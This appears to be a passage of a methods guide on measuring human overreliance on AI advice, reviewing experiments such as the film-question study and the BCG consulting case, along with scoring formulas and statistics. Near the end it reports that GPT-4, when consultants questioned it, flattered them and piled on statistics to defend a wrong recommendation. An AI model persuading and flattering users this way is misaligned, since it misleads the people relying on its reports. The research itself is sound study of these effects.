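A pilot baseline is good enough for choosing items but not for measuring the effect of advice. Some items pass because the pilot group happened to do well, and people will tend to score lower on them next time. Screening runs exaggerate an item's failure rate for the same reason. The main study therefore needs its own unaided group, randomly assigned and given the same time, pay and materials as everyone else.

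### How sure the wrong answer sounds

Researchers can check a model's tone in the replies they have collected from repeated runs. A search for words such as "may", "possibly" and "not certain" will find explicit hedges but miss other signs of uncertainty, such as advice to consult an official source or a long explanation without a definite answer.

Human raters can check whether a model's wrong replies sound less sure than its right ones. They should read a mixture of both, without knowing which are which, and rate how sure each one sounds from 0 to 100. If the wrong replies get clearly lower ratings, participants could identify them by tone alone. The raters should not know the subject well, or they may react to the error itself. Subject experts can then check for blunders unrelated to the question that make the whole reply look unreliable.

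If some runs produce a hedged reply and others a confident one, the researcher can record a confident reply but should report how many of the wrong replies were hedged. Deleting the hedges by hand would turn a natural error into scripted advice.

### Six questions about films

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues completed five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to say "I don't know". All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle or a character's hairstyle. The researchers chose details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a language model would invent an answer. The supplement contains the answer key and all the recorded advice, which makes the experiments unusually easy to audit.

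The assistant was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was easy to build into their survey. They report that it almost always got such questions wrong, though newer models often got them right. Participants never saw the model's name. In the first experiment, they could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. In the other four, they saw a randomly chosen one of three recorded wrong replies.

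The last three experiments also tested payment for accuracy. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the table, each pair of figures gives the rate without AI, then with it.

| Experiment | People | How advice appeared | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
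| **1a** | 314 | On request, live | 35.7%, 6.4% | – | – | – |
| **1b** | 310 | On request, recorded | 43.6%, 2.6% | – | – | – |
| **2** | 812 | On request, recorded | 17.3%, 1.4% | 21.1%, 1.8% | 27.6%, 10.0% | 33.4%, 17.3% |
| **3** | 843 | On request, recorded | 31.7%, 1.7% | 40.7%, 7.8% | 27.8%, 10.5% | 26.9%, 16.0% |
| **4** | 853 | Automatically, recorded | 34.5%, 1.2% | 39.3%, 7.1% | 27.1%, 7.2% | 27.1%, 14.3% |

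Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, it also lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Experiment 2, unpaid participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports these results alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, which comes from a different experiment. In Experiment 2, the fall was from 17% to 1%. Asking people how confident they are may have encouraged them to guess.

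Payment made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 2, those with access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when paid, compared with 5.44 without payment. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. Those who were paid also got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken payment's effect on how often people answered "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

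Even the paid participants answered far too often. Under the payment rule, a person should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, the rates in the table imply that paid participants with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

Showing the advice automatically made little difference. Without payment, 1.2% of answers were "I don't know" in experiment 4, compared with 1.7% in experiment 3, where people had to ask for advice. Accuracy was about three percentage points lower, but this is only a rough comparison because the experiments were separate. People who had to ask for advice did so on nearly every question, so showing it automatically could add little to the effect.

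### The eighteen recorded replies

The answer key lists several acceptable answers to each film question, some of them very general. The table compares these answers with the three recorded replies to each question.

| Question | Recorded replies | Answers that the key accepts | Replies that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal on the bow of the pirate ship, Asterix and Obelix** | Boar; crocodile; wolf | Monster, sea monster, griffin, dragon, bird | None |
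| **Agatha's hairstyle, *The Grand Budapest Hotel*** | Finger waves; two braids looped above the ears; loose waves | Crown braid and its other names, or a braid around the head | None, though "two braids" is close |
| **Team uniform, *Bend It Like Beckham*** | Blue; yellow with black; white with dark blue | White and red, white, red | White |
| **Monica's vehicle, *Like a Cat on a Highway*** | Older Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; vintage Fiat 600 | Blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, or parts of that description, including "a car" and "an old car" | None as written |
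| **Turtle, *Momo*** | Grey; yellow with black; green | Green, brown, blue | Green |
| **Asenath's pet, *Joseph King of Dreams*** | Monkey; falcon; dove | Cat | None |

So at least two of the 18 "wrong" replies give an answer that the key counts as correct. Participants saw one of the three replies at random, so someone who always copied the reply's main point would have averaged 2 correct out of 18, or 11%. A strict marker might reject "white with dark blue" because the real uniform is white and red, which would lower the copier's score to 5.6%. Unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7.2% and 10.5%, about what pure copying would produce. This calculation uses the published key, not individual answers, so it does not prove that everyone copied.

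The car question is even looser. All three replies name the wrong car, but a participant who read any of them and wrote only "a car" would have got credit. The pirate question has a different fault, since it does not specify an album or film. The figurehead changes from book to book, according to a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the supplement that cites the official Asterix website. If so, the answer key may be wrong for some books. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* has a category for questions whose answer depends on an unspecified episode.

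None of this affects the main finding. The fall in "I don't know" answers doesn't depend on the answer key, and neither do the results for confidence or for how often people asked for advice. Accuracy still fell, and would probably have fallen further if all 18 replies had been wrong, because copied replies would then never have been marked correct. Paid and unpaid participants drew from the same replies, so the accidental matches can't explain why payment raised accuracy with the AI. But payment may have encouraged vague answers like "a car", which carry little risk of a penalty.

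The answer key weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that people gave up answers "they knew, or could have reached" for a confident but wrong suggestion. Someone who had seen none of the films could have written "a car" and "green" and got two of the six questions right, or 33%, which is more than the unaided average of 27.5%. Some of the correct answers people abandoned may therefore have been lucky guesses. A participant who would have guessed that a turtle is green, but accepts the suggestion that this one is grey, loses a point without giving up any knowledge. The paper reports accuracy only for all six questions together, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed.

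A baseline this low suits a study of willingness to say "I don't know", which needs questions that most people can't answer, but it is a poor fit for a study of displaced judgment. The researchers also did not record whether participants in the unaided group looked anything up, so that group may have had some help.

The replies do sound sure, and none expresses doubt, although one says that the figurehead is "typically" a wolf. Several contain mistakes that a fan of the film could notice, such as saying that Monica Bellucci plays Monica, when the actress is Paola Cortellesi. The three replies to each question also all differ, so anyone who asked a live model twice might have been told that the figurehead was a boar and then a crocodile. People who see only one recorded reply don't get that warning.

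The researchers could easily have fixed most of the faults before the first participant arrived. They could have replaced the green and white replies with wrong ones, named a particular Asterix film, and asked for the make of Monica's car.

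## Running the session and scoring reliance

Well-tested items can still give a misleading result. If the first three pieces of advice are obviously wrong, participants will probably check everything afterwards. Different scores can also rank the same people differently.

### How often the advice should be wrong

Including more wrong-advice items gives more data per person, but may make people more watchful than they are at work. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an experiment without any AI, people missed targets more often when targets were rarer. Failures of automation seem to follow the same pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an older experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

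*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum et al., 2024) tested this with a simulated AI. Participants looked for a T among L-like shapes in 120 images, and the AI drew a box around anything it identified as a T. One experiment varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%, the latter meaning wrong advice on only 6 images. Correct advice helped people even when the AI was often wrong, but people noticed fewer of its errors when it was very accurate. They also found it much harder to spot a T that the AI had missed than to reject a box around an L.

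A session with half the advice wrong therefore probably understates how often people accept the errors of a reliable assistant, but a realistic error rate produces very little data. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* used a simulated face recognition system about as accurate as modern ones, which left only two errors for each level of time pressure. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44.4% under high time pressure and 31.1% under low, but the study could not establish that the difference between these drops was real.

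Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used an AI that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy, but they selected 16 reviews on which half of its advice was wrong.

A high share of wrong advice is less of a problem if the errors are well disguised, because people can only react to errors they notice. If 20 of 40 items have wrong advice and a participant catches 30% of the errors, they notice 6, and the assistant seems to them to be wrong 15% of the time. This holds only if the participant doesn't learn the right answers during the session.

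Researchers can also measure the effect of the error rate. They could randomly assign participants to two groups and give everyone 40 items, with wrong advice on 4 items in the first group and 12 in the second. The 4 items with wrong advice in the first group would also have wrong advice in the second, at the same positions. If the first group accepts the wrong advice on those 4 items more often, the likely reason is that errors are rarer in that group.

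### The order of the items

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a session layout that other researchers could copy. Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with the help of a simple AI model. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, and randomised the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them. This spread the errors over the session and gave ten successive measurements of overreliance.

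Participants became faster and less careful as they worked. In the groups that did all 50 tasks in one session, agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the tenth, according to the researchers' statistical model. Having other participants do the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart did not reduce overreliance, though the researchers had expected it to, perhaps because people found so many sessions annoying. The study had only 47 participants in four groups, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The rise in agreement could reflect boredom or growing trust in an AI that was usually right.

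Putting one error in every block of five also creates a pattern. A participant who noticed it would know, after catching one error, that the rest of the block had none. Varying the number of errors per block from zero to two would prevent this.

Noticing an error can make people more careful for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to place some right-advice items between an error that people are likely to spot and the next wrong-advice item.

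It is less clear how much the first few items matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. But in *Bias in the Loop*, where people checked an AI's suggestions, the accuracy of the early suggestions made no meaningful difference. Starting everyone with the same few items on which the AI's advice is right is an easy precaution, and it resembles the experience of someone whose assistant has worked well so far.

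The same experiment shows that the answer form can affect reliance. When participants had to type a corrected value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Accepting and rejecting advice should therefore take about the same effort, unless the researcher wants to study how the effort of correcting advice affects reliance.

### A comparison group and a first answer

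The unaided group should include every kind of participant that the study compares. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on the questions where the AI was wrong than people who saw them. Among participants who saw only the AI's label, tutors got 66.0% of these questions wrong and people recruited online got 75.5% wrong. The paper describes this as greater overreliance among the online group, but the tutors may have known more. Separate unaided scores for the two groups would help distinguish these explanations.

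Researchers can also ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, which reveals who changed their mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 asked for an answer first and 4 showed the advice straight away, so at least 2 used both methods.

Asking participants for a first answer may change the reliance it is meant to measure. Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, whereas many people at work ask the assistant before they have formed a view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors that compared sessions with and without a first answer. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they were similarly accurate either way. Guo and colleagues question this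 conclusion because the two groups did not have the same room to improve.

The safest design randomly assigns participants to three groups. One works without AI, one sees the advice immediately, and one answers before seeing the advice and can then revise. Comparing the first two groups shows how much harm wrong advice does under realistic conditions. The third group shows who changed their answers after seeing the advice, and comparing it with the second shows whether asking for a first answer made people more careful. Pay should be the same in all three groups because it can affect reliance. It did in the film-question study by Marcoccia and colleagues, though a bonus made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop*.

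### What to tell participants, and when

Researchers who script or steer an AI's errors usually deceive participants about where the advice comes from. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception, preferably as soon as a participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Many studies of reliance could feasibly use recorded natural errors instead, which makes it hard to justify inventing errors merely for convenience.

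A general warning at the start is honest and reveals little about how often the advice is wrong. Matzen and colleagues, for example, told participants that the algorithm's output "may not be accurate 100% of the time". Telling participants that half of the advice is wrong would also be honest, but it would change how they treat all of it. Feedback after each item has the same drawback.

Researchers should usually explain the errors at the end of each person's session. In an online study, early participants might then warn later ones, so researchers may want to wait until everyone has finished. Waiting is acceptable for a puzzle about shapes, but not for advice on medicines, which someone might act on before it is corrected. The explanation should give the right answer to each item, because saying only that "some advice was wrong" leaves people unsure which advice to disregard. Before explaining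 the errors, researchers should ask whether anything seemed odd, because many people will say afterwards that they suspected something all along.

Participants need an explanation even when the assistant's errors are natural. After seeing a named assistant fail on half the items, they may conclude that it usually fails that often. Researchers should tell participants that those items were chosen because the assistant gets them wrong.

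### Counting accepted errors

The simplest score is the raw acceptance rate:

raw acceptance = wrong-advice items answered as the AI advised ÷ all wrong-advice items

The rate at which people follow wrong advice is easy to calculate and doesn't require them to answer before seeing the advice. Researchers should report it alongside the same rate for right advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's recommended manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when the recommendations were right and 56.6% of the time when they were wrong. The second figure comes from only eight trials per person, but the difference suggests that people were not following the aid blindly.

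The raw acceptance rate does not show how much harm the advice did. Suppose 40 of 100 people get an item right without AI, and only 15 of another 100 get it right after seeing wrong AI advice. If the other 85 all gave the AI's answer, the raw acceptance rate is 85%, but about 60 of them would have been wrong anyway.

net harm = unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice = 40% − 15% = 25 points

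The advice therefore left the group with 25 fewer right answers than the 40 it would otherwise have had, a drop of 62.5%. This is a net figure. For example, 28 people may have given up a right answer while 3 others found it because the advice made them think harder. Comparing the two groups shows only the difference between those numbers, not which people were affected.

### Changes of mind

With a first answer, researchers can count the changes directly. Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios:

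relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers that people corrected by adopting right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = initially right answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Both ratios are 100% for an ideal user. One minus the second is a narrow measure of overreliance, because it counts only people who gave up a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, traces this idea to a 2012 review that called such cases "negative consultations".

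The ratios leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in these cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is sensible, but it also leaves out people who doubted their wrong answer and stopped checking once the AI agreed.

The hotel review experiment had 200 participants. Relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so people gave up 28.1% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Relative AI reliance was only 29.6%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised it to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, and hardly changed self-reliance.

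These figures have two weaknesses. People classified only about 55% of the reviews correctly alone, barely better than chance, so many of the correct answers they gave up were lucky guesses. The ratios also use only part of the data. Each participant received wrong advice on eight reviews but was initially right on only about four of them, so an individual's self-reliance score depends on about four decisions.

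Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if people with AI do better than both the AI alone and people alone. How hard that standard is to meet depends heavily on which items the researchers choose. The AI scored 50% on the selected reviews, so people with AI had to beat only the unaided human score of about 55%. With a typical selection of reviews, they would have had to beat the AI's 86%.

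### Telling right advice from wrong

Someone who rejects most advice can accept few errors without being able to tell right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory separates that ability from a general willingness to accept advice. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) credits the theory to a 1966 book by Green and Swets and calls it a foundation of research on complacency about automation.

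The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice tends to make a better impression, but the two overlap. The person accepts any advice that makes a good enough impression. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice:

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

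Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A second number, the criterion, describes how good an impression the person requires:

criterion = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

A negative criterion means that the person tends to accept advice. Suppose Carla accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while David accepts 70% and 40%.

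| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla** | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.77 |
| **David** | 70% | 40% | 0.52 − (−0.25) = 0.78 | −0.14 |

David overrelies less than Carla, but he is worse at telling right advice from wrong. If Carla became cautious enough to accept only 40% of wrong advice, she would still accept about 78% of right advice, compared with David's 70%.

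Which of them does better depends on how often the assistant is right. If every question has two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means answering correctly, and their accuracy would be as follows.

| Share of advice that is right | Carla's accuracy | David's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **96%** | 88% | 70% |
| **80%** | 80% | 68% |
| **50%** | 65% | 65% |
| **20%** | 50% | 62% |

They would score equally well in a session where half the advice is wrong, although Carla would do far better with a typical modern assistant. Total accuracy in such a session is a poor guide to how well someone uses AI at work.

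Signal detection also helps interpret differences between interfaces. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore accepted about 72% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. Richer interfaces made people follow the advice more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. The richer interfaces would therefore look better if scored on accuracy alone and worse if scored only on wrong-advice items.

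If someone accepts all ten pieces of right advice, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. Right-advice and wrong-advice items must also be similar in other ways, as traps and their routine twins are, because a difference in difficulty would look like a difference in judgment. And d′ measures both subject knowledge and skill in judging advice, since someone who already knows every answer will accept all the right advice and none of the wrong advice.

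### Too much reliance or misplaced reliance

Guo and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong AI answer isn't always overreliance, because it is sensible to defer to a more accurate adviser. They define a person's reliance level as how often that person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person overrelies if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

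Their method compares four scores. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. The third is the best possible score at the person's actual reliance level, and the fourth is what the person really scored. These give two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

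discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose Elena disagrees with an AI on 100 two-option questions, 60 about tax and 40 about local history. The AI is right on 90% of the tax questions and 25% of the history questions. Elena follows it on 50 of the tax questions and 20 of the history questions.

| | How the answers are chosen | Correct answers |
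|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | The AI's answer every time | 54 + 10 = 64 |
| **Benchmark** | The AI's on tax, her own on history | 54 + 30 = 84 |
| **Best at her reliance level of 70%** | The AI's on all tax and 10 history questions | 54 + 25 = 79 |
| **Elena** | As described above | 46 + 20 = 66 |

Her reliance loss is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is 13 ÷ 20, or 65%. She follows the AI somewhat too often, but she loses much more by following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to trust the AI less would not solve the main problem, but telling her that it is weak on local history would.

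Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment on LSAT questions by Gagan Bansal and co-authors. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because they encouraged overreliance. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together.

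The method is difficult to apply to a small set of engineered items because researchers have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right given everything the person can see. If every item is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, and researchers who calculate carelessly will treat the ideal decision-maker as knowing every answer. Guo and colleagues deal with this by also grouping similar items, which requires far more than 40 items. The benchmark also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is wrong in the session. A participant who reasonably expects 5% of the advice to be wrong, when the researchers have made 50% of it wrong, will seem to overrely through no fault of their own.

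Most studies with engineered items should report net harm as the main result, alongside acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The two ratios are worth adding if one group answered before seeing the advice, and d′ is worth adding if the items are well matched. Guo and colleagues' method is better suited to large sets of ordinary cases.

### Why six items are not enough

All these scores depend on which items a study uses, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Suppose acceptance rates vary across items with a standard deviation of 0.20. If a study uses six items, the choice of items alone gives its average acceptance rate a standard error of 0.20 ÷ √6, or about 0.08, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it.

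The full calculation has three parts:

standard error² = item variance ÷ items + person variance ÷ people + remaining variance ÷ (items × people)

The table assumes that people also differ with a standard deviation of 0.20, that the remaining standard deviation is 0.40, and that everyone does every item. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| | 6 items | 24 items | 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
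| **50 people** | 8.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| **200 people** | 8.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| **2,000 people** | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Testing 50 people on 24 items gives a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate than testing 2,000 people on six. With six items, researchers also have to estimate the variation between items from the same six, which widens the margin of error to about 21 points, so an observed acceptance rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from 39% to 81%.

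Drawing each participant's items at random from a larger pool reduces the standard error without giving participants more work. If 200 people each answer a random 6 of 60 items, the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 8.4 if they all answer the same six. However, researchers have to build ten times as many items.

The analysis should also treat both people and items as samples. A common model for this is:

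log-odds of accepting = overall level + effect of the condition + this person's tendency + this item's pull

The model estimates how much people and items vary, and widens the margin of error accordingly. Without the term for items, it would treat 200 people's answers to one tempting item as 200 separate pieces of evidence about tempting items in general. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for making this mistake when they generalised from a few words to a whole language.

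Comparing two interfaces on the same items is easier, because an item that is tempting with one interface is usually tempting with the other. But an interface may help with some errors and not others, so the statistical model should let the interface's effect vary between items. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across items, six items leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the difference between interfaces.

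A study with a single item, such as the consulting case by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, provides no information about how much items vary, and no statistical model can make up for that.

### A quiz with natural errors

In the quiz contest that Gor and colleagues studied, teams rarely gave up a right first answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of the time) and missed few chances to be helped (3.9%). Most experiments with engineered items produce much higher rates of both. Teams in the contest gave the right answer 81.7% of the time with AI, compared with 42.8% for their first answers.

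Most of the cases behind the 1.7% put little pressure on the team. In the table of results, teams were initially right in 666 cases, and at least one of the two agents supported their answer in 604 of them. Teams gave up a right answer in only 0.5% of those 604 cases, but in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither agent supported them. That 12.9% is only eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%, but it is a better comparison than the 1.7% for a study in which a single assistant contradicts the participant.

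The exact percentages also need some caution. The table lists 666 cases for overreliance and 998 for underreliance, a total of 1,664, but the study recorded only 1,440 decisions. The formal definition of overreliance requires at least one agent to be wrong, but the 666 cases seem to include many in which both were right.

The 1.7% excludes cases where the team had no answer or was unsure, which is when people rely on AI most. These made up about half of all cases, and in them teams adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. So in roughly 13% of all decisions, an unsure team adopted a wrong answer from an agent (0.507 × 0.963 × 0.266). These count as overreliance under the broader definition, but few were errors of judgment, since a team with no answer loses nothing by trying the AI's.

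How often people fail to benefit from AI also depends on the situation. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. In other situations, they missed only 2.0% of their chances to correct a mistake.

Even if the definitions matched, the quiz figures would not be comparable with rates from engineered items, because wrong advice is much more common in engineered sessions. Suppose someone accepts half of all deceptively wrong answers, and 4% of an assistant's everyday answers are deceptively wrong. That person will accept a wrong answer on 2% of everyday questions, so an experimenter could accurately report a rate of 50% while an observer of the person's daily work accurately reports 2%.

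### Open-ended work and behavioural traces

A report or travel plan has no single answer to accept or reject. Researchers can instead plant errors in the AI's output and check which ones survive:

survival rate = planted errors in the final work ÷ planted errors the person saw

An error can disappear because the writer corrected it or because they cut the paragraph to save space, so researchers should count corrections and deletions separately. They should also check how often the same false claims appear in unaided work.

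Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using an AI whose answers contained planted errors. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. People who kept more of the errors tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and return to the AI's answers repeatedly. Some had doubts and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. The researchers had told participants to use the AI and to take the task seriously or risk losing pay, so some of this reliance may have been obedience.

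Scoring overreliance requires more than measuring how closely a text resembles the AI's suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured this resemblance with 47 people who wrote about a short story. It also compared the suggestions with texts written without AI, which shows how much resemblance arises by chance. But the suggestions had been checked for accuracy and included no misleading content, so the results show how much people adopted, not whether they would have adopted errors.

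Recordings of behaviour can help explain a score but cannot replace it. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, which also tracked participants' gaze and heart rate, people often ran general checks that could not have revealed the hidden defect, and remained confident that the code was right. These participants would have seemed careful if judged by the number of checks they ran.

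## Consulting: one business case with a misleading spreadsheet

The best-known experiment on AI reliance in office work took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in May and June 2023. In the working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported that consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, were less likely to solve one business case than consultants who worked without it. *Organization Science* published a revised version under the same title in March 2026.

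Of the 758 consultants, 373 worked on this case. The other 385 developed and marketed a new shoe in 18 steps that the researchers chose to suit GPT-4. On those steps, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, were about 25% faster and got marks about 32% higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

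### Building the case

The researchers started from a case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. Participants got a spreadsheet of financial data for Kleding, a fictional clothing company, and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words to the chief executive. They had to recommend which of three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue, support the choice with data or quotations, and suggest ways to improve the brand.

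The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The invented brand question about a one-off order works the same way. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

The researchers needed several rounds of pretesting and revision to find such an error. They wanted GPT-4 to fail even when someone pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews, and they had difficulty designing a task on which skilled consultants would consistently do better than the AI. Co-author Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the aim was a problem that people could solve but that the AI would give a "wrong, but convincing" answer to.

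Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) explain in BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, that the case was complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong, but that participants could still solve it by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through. Some participants who used GPT-4 may therefore have received the right answer from it. The researchers do not report how often GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand, so readers cannot calculate a raw acceptance rate from the published results.

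### Fewer right answers, better-sounding memos

All participants first solved a similar case, about Kleding's sales channels, without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for the brand case.

| | Consultants | Correct brand | Average time | Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| **GPT-4** | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
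| **GPT-4 and a prompting overview** | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65.2% of the time, 19 percentage points below the 84.5% of the group without it. The abstract of the journal version describes them as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative fall was 23%, the figure that Candelon and colleagues give.

Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 85 chose the wrong brand. At the error rate of the group without it, about 38 would have. Access to GPT-4 therefore led to roughly 47 extra wrong recommendations, or about one for every five people who had it. Skill at such cases gave little protection, since even the consultants who had done best on the first case did 17% worse with GPT-4.

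The memos written with GPT-4 were nevertheless more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo for the clarity and coherence of its reasoning. GPT-4 raised these scores whether or not the recommendation was correct, though the estimated increase for wrong memos is imprecise because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7 on average, compared with about 6 for correct memos written without it. A manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong one.

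### Saved effort or misplaced trust

Two things could explain why consultants did worse with GPT-4. Some may have weighed its answer and wrongly believed it. Others may have stopped reading once they had a good draft, without firmly believing it was right. A warning about errors might help the first group, while the second might need a reason to read the interviews.

The times in the table are consistent with participants saving effort. Work time fell by 18% with GPT-4 and by 30% with GPT-4 and the overview, although everyone had a full hour. High-quality work earned recognition that counted towards annual bonuses, and BCG does not consider time spent when it evaluates work delivered on schedule. But participants could move on as soon as they finished, and the whole experiment took five hours.

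However, finishing faster does not prove that a consultant read carelessly. GPT-4 can draft a 600-word memo in seconds, so a consultant could read every interview closely and still finish early. To separate careless reading from faster drafting, researchers could record how long each person had the interviews open, or make everyone read them for ten minutes before the assistant became available.

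The conversation records give more direct evidence that some people saved effort. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a later analysis of the same 244 consultants. It found that 27% of them handed the whole task to GPT-4 in one or two exchanges, and 44% of that group submitted its output unchanged. That is about 29 people, or 12% of everyone who had GPT-4. Mollick points to an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless.

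Other consultants questioned the answer and still ended up believing it. Many told the researchers informally that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. Dylan Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes an analysis of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it in the chat. GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics supporting its original choice. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same recommendation. The analysis has no comparison group whose assistant changed its recommendation when questioned, so it cannot show how many wrong memos this caused. It does show that a consultant could try hard to check the recommendation and learn nothing, because the evidence against it was in the interviews, not the chat.

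The most accurate users were the 14% who did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help, such as how to calculate a growth rate. Because the consultants chose how to use GPT-4, these users may have been more careful or better at such cases to begin with, and others might not gain as much by copying them.

### Why the training did not help

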